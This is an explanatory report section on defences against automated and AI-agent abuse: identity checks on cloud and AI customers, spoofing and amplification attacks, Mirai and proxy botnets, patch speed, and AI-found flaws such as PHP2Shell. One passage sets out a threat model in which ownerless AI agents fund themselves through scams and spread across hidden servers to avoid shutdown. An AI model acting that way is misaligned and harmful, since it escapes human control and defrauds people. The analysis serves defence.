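Most proposals for identity checks by cloud companies borrow from the rules for banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Most customers would not be checked, but most misused agents would also be missed, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. An agent that uses an AI company's model over the internet needs only an ordinary server.

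The US government has considered a check with a much lower threshold. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write rules for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The department published a proposal three years later. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to collect details such as each customer's name, address and means of payment, and the department could restrict the accounts of people or countries linked to serious cyberattacks. Companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, as a 2023 order required.

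The department hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, which he left in place. Even if such a rule took effect, it would cover only foreign customers. A company would have to check everyone to find out who is foreign, and a foreign attacker could present a stolen American identity. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires member states to make domain registrars and registries collect and verify their customers' details.

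Criminals can also buy accounts that have already passed a check. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists websites that offer email, hosting, social media and payment accounts, including supposedly verified Stripe and Shopify accounts. Commsrisk reports that scammers pay a premium for verified internet phone accounts when they can't pass the checks themselves. This is evidence that the checks raise criminals' costs but don't keep them out.

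How much a check adds to the cost of an attack depends on what the supplier does afterwards. If a verified account costs *A* and the attacker can make *m* attempts before the supplier closes it, the account adds *A*/*m* to the cost of each attempt. Suppose the gift-card thief from the start of this report needs a $40 hosting account. If the account lasts for 10,000 attempts, it adds 0.4 cents to each. If the supplier closes it after 100, it adds 40 cents, which is more than the 30 cents the thief could expect from each attempt once the shops had added their barrier. An identity check at sign-up therefore adds little to the cost of each attempt unless the supplier also investigates complaints quickly and recognises a banned customer who returns.

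Suppliers have commercial reasons to make sign-up easier, and AI agents add another. In June 2026 Cloudflare deliberately made sign-up easier for agents by introducing temporary accounts. This helps honest users, because an agent is much less useful if it has to wait for a person to open an account. The risk depends mainly on what a temporary account can do before it expires. An account that can only publish a small test page is of little use to a thief, unless the thief can open thousands of them or needs the page for only an hour of phishing.

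### Checks on users of AI models

AI companies can also ask for identification before providing their most capable models or allowing risky uses. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users more freedom to use its models for security work.

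A security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find a way into a company's network, and the wording of the request often doesn't reveal which of them is asking. Refusing everyone would deprive defenders of a useful tool. If the model's supplier has checked who the tester is, it can allow the request, keep a record and close the account if the tester turns out to be attacking strangers.

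Attackers can get around such a check by stealing a verified customer's account or buying access from an illegal reseller, as the NCSC says some already do. A reseller who serves many criminals through a few accounts produces unusual traffic, which the AI company may be able to spot. The company cannot do this when someone runs a downloaded model.

Checks on new AI models can still help even though attackers can download other models. If downloadable models lag four to six months behind, as AISI suggests, a check on a new model could give defenders that long to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without checks. The delay is shorter if the restricted model leaks. It also does little to prevent attacks that older models can already carry out, which probably include many of those that British officials saw in autumn 2026.

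Someone who downloads a large model still needs powerful hardware to run it, and many people would have to rent it from a cloud company. That company's checks could replace some of the control that the AI company has lost. These checks don't cover models small enough to run on a home computer, and the cloud company may not be able to tell an agent attacking websites from one testing them.

### Agents without an owner

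Supplier checks might matter most for an agent that no person controls. Such an agent would have to run on a copy of a model that the model's developer doesn't control, and earn enough money to pay for its own computing. It could spend any surplus on running more copies of itself.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a scenario in which AI agents get money through crimes such as email scams against businesses, spend it on computing, and spread over many hidden locations so that the authorities can't easily shut them all down. METR found no obstacle that would reliably stop capable agents at any of these steps, but it did not forecast that they would get through all of them.

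Critics reply that stopping an agent from paying for computing is easier than stopping crime. A scam can be over in a day, and the scammer never has to deal with the victim again. An agent that rents computing has to keep dealing with a supplier, who knows where the machines are, receives regular payments and can switch the machines off. A human criminal who loses a server can wait a few months and start again, but an agent can't do anything without a machine to run on.

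The spam studies give some support to both sides. Card payments were a good place to intervene because sellers needed one of two large networks and a willing bank. Computing looks more like hosting, which has many providers in many countries, and McColo's customers found replacements within months. But computers that can run a very capable model are scarcer than those that can host a spammer's website. An agent might also hijack other people's machines, which payment checks wouldn't stop, or persuade a person to rent computing for it, in which case an identity check would find a real customer.

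Supplier checks wouldn't have to be perfect to contain such agents. Suppose each copy earns enough in a month to pay for *g* new copies, and suppliers then shut down a fraction *q* of all copies. A population of *N* copies becomes

*N*(1 + *g*)(1 − *q*)

after a month, and it shrinks if *q* is larger than *g*/(1 + *g*). If every two copies can pay for one more each month, *g* is 0.5 and suppliers have to shut down more than a third of the copies each month. At 20% a month, the population would still grow by a fifth. At 40%, it would shrink by a tenth. Payment delays would help by reducing *g*, since an agent can't spend money it hasn't yet received.

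These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also treats every copy as equally easy to find. If a few suppliers never check anyone, the agents that use them will survive and multiply, however strict other suppliers become. The critics' case is therefore strongest if suppliers share what they learn about such agents and if networks are willing to disconnect careless suppliers, as they eventually did with McColo.

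## Filtering and clean-up by network operators

Networks rarely disconnect a whole company, as they did with McColo. More routinely, network operators such as internet providers can drop packets with forged addresses and help customers remove malware from infected devices. This makes it harder for attackers to use other people's machines to flood a website with traffic or to pass for an ordinary household.

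### Small requests, large replies

A denial-of-service attack sends a website or network more traffic than it can handle, so real visitors can't get through. Most attackers don't have enough bandwidth to do this alone, but they can multiply their traffic by using badly configured servers that send large replies to small requests.

Data crosses the internet in packets, each labelled with the sender's address and the destination address. The sending computer fills in both, so it can enter a false sender's address.

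1. The attacker sends a short request to a public server and gives the victim's address as the sender.
2. The server sends its much longer reply to the victim.
3. The attacker does the same with thousands of other servers, and all the replies arrive at the victim together.

*Exit from Hell?* (Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, 2014) described time servers, which computers use to set their clocks, as by far the worst of the known amplifiers. Many accepted a command called "monlist", which returned a list of up to 600 recent clients, about 44 kilobytes of data. At worst, the reply was 4,670 times as large as the request.

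An attacker who sends *b* megabits per second to servers that multiply traffic by *a* hits the victim with *ab*. At the maximum factor, 86 megabits per second would become

86 × 4,670 ≈ 400,000 megabits, or 400 gigabits, per second

Cloudflare saw an attack of that size on a French hosting company in February 2014, the largest anyone had observed until then. The attacker probably needed more than 86 megabits per second, because a server with few recent clients returns a shorter list.

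### Who pays for filtering

Operators can stop the first step with source address validation. An operator knows which addresses belong to its network, so its routers can drop outgoing packets that carry any other source address. This works best close to the sender, because traffic in the core of the internet often takes different routes in each direction, which makes it hard to determine which source addresses are valid at a given router.

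The operator pays for the filtering, and a mistake could block its own customers' legitimate traffic. The filtering protects potential victims on other networks, but the operator remains exposed to forged packets from networks that don't filter. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) argue in *SAVing the Internet* that this mismatch has held back adoption. Worm throttling had the same mismatch between who pays and who benefits.

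Partial adoption also provides limited protection. CAIDA's *Spoofer*, a guide from the research group that measures filtering, points out that a single unfiltered network lets an attacker send forged packets to the entire internet. If half of all networks filter, the attacker can rent a server in the other half.

Filtering out traffic with forged addresses does not stop an AI agent that browses a shop or tries stolen passwords. Such an agent does not forge its address, because it needs to read the shop's replies, which would then go to someone else.

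### Twenty years of measurements

Since 2005, volunteers for the Spoofer project have run a program that tries to send forged packets from their own networks to the project's servers. The table gives the share of tests in which forged packets got out of the network. It excludes connections behind address translation, a function of most home routers that often rewrites or blocks forged packets. The 2006 and 2019 figures come from *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, by Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, and the latest from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, whose unlabelled tables appear to show the same kind of test.

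| Forged packets got out of | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Latest rolling year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of addresses | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| Networks, from at least one block | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Luckie and colleagues concluded that filtering hadn't generally improved, and the latest count gives little reason to think otherwise. The share of networks found to have filtering gaps has risen since 2006, but this may partly be because more thorough testing is more likely to find a gap in each network.

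A January 2026 measurement found far less filtering. In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report consistent filtering of outgoing packets in only 11.0% of tested networks that use IPv4, the older and more common kind of internet address. But they added remote tests, which lower the figure because they can detect networks that fail to filter but can't confirm those that do. Spoofer probably overstates filtering, because people who volunteer to test their networks tend to care about security.

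Reminders have had limited success. The Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to operators between 2016 and 2018, and when it stopped, the rate of repairs didn't fall. Luckie and colleagues inferred that the emails had no measurable effect. The project now names unfiltered networks on public mailing lists. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists six networks in the United States and Canada that appeared to have fixed their filtering that month. Luckie and colleagues think that only equipment makers can reach most of the remaining networks, by switching filtering on by default. Spoofer's funding has lapsed, and the project depends on donations.

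### Repairing the time servers

A campaign to repair the amplifiers did much better. Kührer and colleagues scanned the internet each week from November 2013 and gave lists of vulnerable time servers to internet providers and emergency response teams. Security organisations and the equipment maker Cisco published instructions for turning off monlist, which server owners can usually do without any drawback.

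| Date | Time servers that answered monlist |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2013 | 1,651,199 |
| 24 February 2014 | 126,080 |
| 20 June 2014 | 87,463 |

The number fell by 92% in ten weeks. Kührer and colleagues can't prove that their lists caused this, since attacks were also in the news, but they could compare it with the change in millions of other time servers that answered only a different command, which multiplies traffic about 24 times. The published instructions fixed that flaw too, but the researchers didn't put these servers on their lists. The number of these servers fell by only about 18%, which suggests that contacting operators directly made much of the difference, although operators also had more reason to fix the worse flaw.

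This clean-up was much more successful than Spoofer's emails, probably partly because a server used in an attack also burdens its own network with outgoing traffic. Turning off a command that few people need is also easier than maintaining a list of valid addresses. Personal contacts seem to have helped as well. Only 2.6% of the vulnerable servers in the United States were still vulnerable in February, compared with 47.9% in Taiwan, where the researchers knew fewer people.

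Even so, the remaining servers could have done a lot of damage. Each of the 87,463 would have needed to send only 13 full-length replies a second to produce a combined 400 gigabits per second. Attackers also had alternatives, including more than 23 million open DNS servers, whose number barely changed during the campaign.

Kührer and colleagues expected that attackers would next exploit TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages. A TCP connection opens with a message that the other side must confirm, which should defeat forgery, but some devices resend an unconfirmed message 20 times or more. In 2018, attackers found a stronger amplifier in Memcached, a program that speeds up websites by keeping data in memory. They used it to attack the code-hosting site GitHub at 1.35 terabits per second according to Luckie and colleagues, or 1.7 according to CAIDA, both more than three times the 2014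 record.

### Mirai and factory passwords

An attacker with enough infected devices doesn't need forged addresses or amplifiers. The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, built botnets from cameras, routers and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins, then tried a built-in list of common factory usernames and passwords. If a login worked, the attacker's servers installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching for others.

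*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that over 87% of infected devices were on consumer broadband networks. A researcher who detects an infected camera usually can't tell whose it is, but the internet provider can look up the customer.

Çetin and colleagues tested two ways of using that knowledge at a European provider with several million customers. They randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider isolated the first group in a "walled garden", where the browser showed a warning with cleaning instructions and only 41 approved domains worked, including banking and webmail. It emailed the instructions to the second group and did not notify the third group for two weeks.

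| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Isolation clearly worked better than sending no warning, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had about 40 people. Email warnings made no detectable difference. Isolated customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done, so the provider didn't force them to fix anything, but the interruption made the warning hard to miss.

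The high number of customers in the third group who got rid of Mirai is partly explained by the fact that it doesn't survive a restart. A restart should have helped only briefly, since unprotected devices in the laboratory were reinfected within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had isolated earlier, only five showed signs of infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. Many customers had run antivirus software on their computers, but that doesn't clean or protect a camera.

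The researchers doubted that many providers would adopt isolation, because they have little incentive to pay for it. An isolated customer may call the help desk or switch providers, while the people attacked through the customer's camera are usually elsewhere. This provider didn't isolate customers of its cheaper brand.

### Laws against default passwords

Banning shared factory passwords puts the cost on manufacturers instead. Since January 2020, California has required reasonable security in connected devices. If a device accepts logins from outside the home network, its maker can comply by giving each unit a different password or by making the owner set a new one before first use. In April 2024, the UK banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet.

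These laws should defeat Mirai's original method on new devices that comply. Their effect on the number of infections is hard to measure because old cameras stay in use for years, botnets also infect devices in countries without such laws, and police action or better routers could also reduce infections. Makers may also sell one compliant model everywhere, which would spread the benefit but leave researchers without unaffected countries for comparison.

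Attackers can also exploit software flaws, which automatic updates can repair, or get malware onto a device before anyone buys it.

### The botnets of 2026

Both methods contributed to the largest recent botnets. In *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, Krebs (2026) describes XCPE, a botnet made up mainly of Android television boxes. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had included the malware. It loaded when the owner first switched the box on, so a unique password wouldn't have helped.

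Another botnet, Kimwolf, infected millions of television boxes by exploiting residential proxy services. A flaw in many of these services let attackers reach other devices on the same home network as the proxy. Kimwolf then launched record-breaking denial-of-service attacks.

Attack counts give a confusing picture of the trend. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026 (Divya, 2026, *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*). The security company NetScout recorded just over 9.1 million in the first half of the year (Gibson, 2026, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*). Cloudflare's monthly rate is four times as high, but the companies protect different networks and may count attacks differently. In September, Woollacott (2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*)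 reported that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense. A count can miss such a change if it gives small and record-size attacks equal weight.

### Renting out other people's homes

Infected boxes can also be used to earn money quietly. *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (Krebs, 2026) describes malware that turns a television box into a residential proxy by registering it with a server, keeping an encrypted connection open and relaying traffic on demand.

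*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that proxy software also comes in phone apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Some people knowingly install it for a small payment. In June 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reported an estimate from the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, that proxy services had used 20 million American internet connections.

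Researchers, companies and police took three notable actions against these networks in 2026.

- **January:** The security company Synthient published its research on Kimwolf. Dozens of proxy services then fixed the flaw, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller botnets whose attacks network operators could handle more easily.
- **July:** The FBI seized hundreds of domains connected to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the publicly traded company Alarum Technologies. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, reports that security firms had linked it to Popa's two million or more devices.
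- **November:** Google and its partners took down the domains and servers that controlled XCPE's 1.3 million boxes. Google expected this to cut the botnet off from at least 10 million other devices.

These numbers measure how many devices the operators lost, not how much abuse stopped. Google noted that the proxy services and ad fraudsters who used XCPE had other ways to distribute their software. The boxes also remain in people's homes, as infected computers did after McColo went offline, so a new controller might be able to use them again.

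Unlike anonymous criminals, some proxy companies have offices, investors and a public name, so courts and police can reach them. But this can also make them look respectable. Google's report named Honeygain among the services whose software XCPE devices routinely downloaded. Honeygain's owner, Oxylabs, had just raised $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion, and didn't respond to Krebs's request for comment.

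Krebs links residential proxies to AI mainly through the mass copying of websites for AI projects. This shows demand from people who collect data for AI, but not that misused agents send their traffic through these proxies. An agent could easily do so, since using a proxy usually takes only an address and a password in the software's settings.

### What operators can see

Whittaker describes internet providers as alarmed by a threat they know exists but can't see well. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see which addresses a home contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but not the contents of that data.

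That is often enough to notice a flood. A television box that sends 10 megabits per second continuously uploads 108 gigabytes in a day. But in the earlier example of login attempts through 50,000 proxies, each home relays only one attempt an hour. At 20 kilobytes per attempt, that is less than half a megabyte a day, often less than a single phone photo. The constant connection to the proxy company's server doesn't stand out much either, because doorbells and messaging apps also keep connections open.

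Operators therefore depend on researchers to identify the servers that control proxy networks. They can then block those servers or warn the customers whose devices contact them. Outside reports can miss many infected devices. In Çetin and colleagues' study, the provider relied on a feed from the nonprofit Shadowserver, which detected only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers found each day by monitoring unused internet addresses. The researchers could detect Mirai this way because infected devices contacted addresses at random. This monitoring would never detect a device that only relays traffic to real websites.

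Even when a warning is correct, restarting a TV box that came with malware probably won't clean it, and the owner may have to throw it away. Many people bought these boxes to watch hundreds of pirated television channels and may prefer to keep them. A website can block the home's IP address instead, but that also blocks everyone who lives there.

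## Finding and repairing software flaws faster

Dozens of proxy services helped weaken the Kimwolf botnet by fixing a flaw in their own software. A patch can completely stop one kind of attack on every machine that installs it. Attackers then have to find another flaw, whereas they can respond to a rate limit by slowing down. But it is hard to get a patch written and installed before somebody exploits the flaw.

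### How long a system stays exposed

The race usually runs as follows when the person who finds the flaw wants it fixed.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker.
2. The maker writes and tests a patch while both keep quiet. This is called coordinated disclosure.
3. The maker releases the patch and describes the flaw, usually under a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue.
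4. The owners of affected systems install the patch.

A system is exposed once an attacker can exploit a flaw in it, and stays exposed until the owner installs a patch or otherwise blocks access to the flaw. If an attacker finds the flaw first, exposure begins before the software's maker knows about it. Releasing a patch can also start the exposure, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

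Suppose attackers learn of a flaw on day 0, the maker releases a patch *R* days later, and half of the remaining unpatched servers install it every *H* days. The average server is then exposed for

*R* + *H*/ln 2 ≈ *R* + 1.44*H* days

| Patch released after | Half of the rest install it every | Average exposure | Still unpatched on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 53 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 44 days | 41% |
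| 10 days | 3 days | 14 days | 0.1% |

Releasing the patch nine days sooner reduces the average exposure by only a sixth. Installing it ten times faster reduces it by almost three-quarters.

AI can also shorten the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working attack. If an agent cut that time from 30 days to one, only about 2% of these slow-moving servers would be safe when the attack was ready, instead of half. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that defenders can no longer assume they have time to patch once a flaw becomes known. They cite, among other examples, a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of flaws from public information.

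### Worms, firewalls and automatic updates

Several of the worst worms of the early 2000s exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Code Red spread about a month after the patch, Blaster less than four weeks after, and Slammer six months after. Eric Rescorla found similar delays in 2002 when he tracked web servers with a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. More than two-thirds were still vulnerable two weeks after the announcement, and many administrators patched only when a worm began to exploit the flaw.

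Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004, turned on a firewall by default and prompted users to switch on automatic updates. The firewall dropped unsolicited incoming connections. The Blaster worm needed such a connection to reach the flawed part of Windows, so the firewall would have blocked it even on an unpatched computer. Automatic updates repaired flaws without the owner having to read a security notice.

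Worms that spread this way became rarer on home computers, but nobody ran a controlled comparison, and home routers were also blocking many incoming connections by then. The protection had gaps inside offices, where computers often accept connections from one another. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. In 2017, WannaCry spread through a flaw that had been patched two months earlier.

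Automatic updates also create a risk, because a faulty one reaches everybody at once. In July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A criminal who takes over a software project can distribute malware the same way, so some developers wait before using new packages. Software makers can reduce the danger of faulty updates by sending each one to a small share of users first, though this leaves everyone else exposed a little longer to the flaws it fixes.

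### Telling owners about Heartbleed

Owners who don't use automatic updates may not know that they need a patch. After the discovery of Heartbleed, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested whether telling them helps. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. It became public on 7 April 2014. The largest websites reacted within a day or two, but patching soon slowed, and about 3% of the popular sites that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later.

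Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers looked up the contacts for about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups, emailed one on 28 April and waited until 7 May to email the other. By then, 39.5% of the notified group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the other group. The emails raised the patching rate by nearly half, although most of the notified group had still not begun patching.

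The Heartbleed emails worked better than the Spoofer project's emails about forged addresses or the European provider's emails about Mirai. A likely reason is that Heartbleed endangered the server owner's own secrets, whereas unfiltered networks and infected cameras mostly harm other people. The Heartbleed emails also came after weeks of news coverage, so they may have worked mainly by telling owners which machines they had missed.

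### Writing code with fewer flaws

Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Languages such as C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent this. Memory-safe languages, including Java and Rust, check for such errors automatically, either when the program is built or while it runs.

Google has used memory-safe languages for a growing share of new Android code since about 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the percentage did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its older C and C++ code. Some of that gap may exist because attackers and researchers have had less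 time to study the Rust code.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Developers gradually find and fix flaws in existing code, so five-year-old code has several times fewer flaws per line than new code. The method works well for a company that keeps developing its product, but it doesn't protect phones that no longer get updates. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as letting one customer open another's orders.

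### What AI finds and what people fix

AI systems can search old code much faster than people can rewrite it. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, though Adkins and colleagues describe them as new, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. Planted flaws make a fair contest because the organisers know the right answers, but real projects also have to check that a patch doesn't break anything for their users.

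| Project | Flaws found | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| DARPA's final, real flaws | 18 | 11 |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing at its launch | Thousands | Under 1% |

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. At launch, most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Software makers had had little time to fix them, so that count is not a fair measure of the whole project, but it shows that flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed.

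Google has tools for both finding and repairing flaws. Its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source software by August 2025, according to Adkins and colleagues. By October 2025, Google had also contributed 72 security fixes written with another tool, CodeMender. OpenAI introduced a flaw-finding agent, Aardvark, that same month. Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in OpenAI's tests, and ten of its discoveries in open-source projects had received CVE numbers. OpenAI later gave open-source projects access to its restricted security models through a programme called Patch the Planet.

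Most open-source projects have few people to deal with the results. The developers of curl, a program that moves data between computers, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 after a flood of poor ones, many written with AI. PHP, a language used by around 70% of websites, has a similar problem. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and paid developers handles the reports, and that somebody reads each one and tries to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published CVEs for 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

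A false report takes almost no effort to generate but can take a developer hours to disprove. If a team can check ten reports a week and 15 arrive, it has a backlog of 100 after 20 weeks, and any of those reports could describe a critical flaw. AI can help with sorting, and PHP's team uses it to validate reports and group those with the same cause. People still make each decision and work on each patch.

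### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, tested almost every part of this process. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious one to 2024, when a developer was fixing a problem found in an outside audit. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could keep half-finished internal data and later treat it as valid. Because of the second flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

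In 2024 the security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the first flaw, but nobody found a way. Each possible repair had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might make PHP easier to crash, and another would require changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus but couldn't agree on a repair, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

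AI then helped turn the suspicion into a working attack. The security company Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 11 August it reported that a stranger could exploit the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. PHP had also been scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the Foundation says it was the August and September reports that made the full danger clear.

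The repair became the Foundation's top security priority. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Meanwhile, the developers arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patches before the public. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, attributes the secrecy to how quickly AI models can write an attack for a newly disclosed flaw.

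The secret lasted ten weeks. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Pearlman recounts that the first leaks gave the severity score as 10 out of 10, when it was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack, and the software company Chainguard published software containing the fix. Many websites went offline as a precaution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks did too.

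PHP released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that the flaws affected every PHP installation that handled web requests, and that no measure other than patching gave complete protection. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), found that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

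At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, according to Amazon. That attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

Exploitation attempts multiplied after the release, and Cloudflare soon counted millions. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials still knew of none that had worked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October, although *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the feared mass attacks had not followed. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government.

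In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle the question, because the precautions may have prevented others. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) attributes the small number both to big hosts getting patches early and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible. Giving big hosts early patches can work again in the next emergency, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

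The October patches also left critical flaws unrepaired. One was made public on 23 October with a patch due only around 19 November, so attackers had the details for nearly four weeks before an official fix (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). The November release repaired seven critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Four days later, another flaw reopened the same route (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). An owner who patched promptly in October and then stopped checking for updates was exposed again within a month.

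PHP itself is written in C, and both original flaws involved misuse of memory. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented them, but the extensions that made the patch so difficult would also make it difficult to rewrite PHP in one.

### Replacing weak cryptography

Some flaws lie in the mathematics that programs rely on, so correcting a few lines of code doesn't help. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

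Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks could be at risk within days or weeks. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography, in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). His advice is a cautious assumption for planning and isn't evidence that anyone can break either one.

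Many protections outside the agent depend on such cryptography. Passkeys, verified email, Web Bot Auth and software updates all use digital signatures. Someone who could forge a software maker's signature could pass off malware as a patch. Signatures remain useful if everyone replaces them before an attacker can forge them. Encrypted messages are harder to protect, because spies can copy them now and read them once they can break the encryption, even if the sender has since switched to a stronger kind.

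On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Its advice begins with listing where an organisation uses public-key cryptography and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and an earlier order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Eight large technology companies supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own transitions in the first half of 2027.

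The newer standards may not stay secure forever either. In separate research published that week, Anthropic found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method doesn't break them in practice, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, but Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in their long-term security. Otto therefore reports growing emphasis on crypto-agility, which means being able to replace one method with another without rebuilding the whole system. An organisation that spends years installing a new method and can't change it again would be in the same position if someone weakened that one too.

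### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Optimists argue that defenders need to repair each flaw only once. If AI finds a flaw in PHP and the developers patch it, every website that uses PHP can install the patch, and attackers can no longer exploit that flaw on updated servers. Developers can also search their code before release, using plans and tests that outsiders lack. Because a program has a limited number of flaws, defenders who search hard enough might eventually leave very few for attackers to find.

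That last step depends on developers fixing flaws faster than they add new ones. PHP's incomplete October fix shows that patches can contain mistakes too. AI also writes a lot of new software now, and if people release it without careful checks, the number of flaws could grow even as people get better at finding them.

The argument that attackers benefit starts with servers that nobody updates. Suppose a million servers run a flawed program, and 95% of their owners install the patch within a day. The other 50,000 servers are now in more danger, because attackers can learn from the patch what to look for. The owner of a small server can no longer hope to be overlooked, because an agent could try all 50,000 for $2,500 if each attempt cost five cents (an invented figure).

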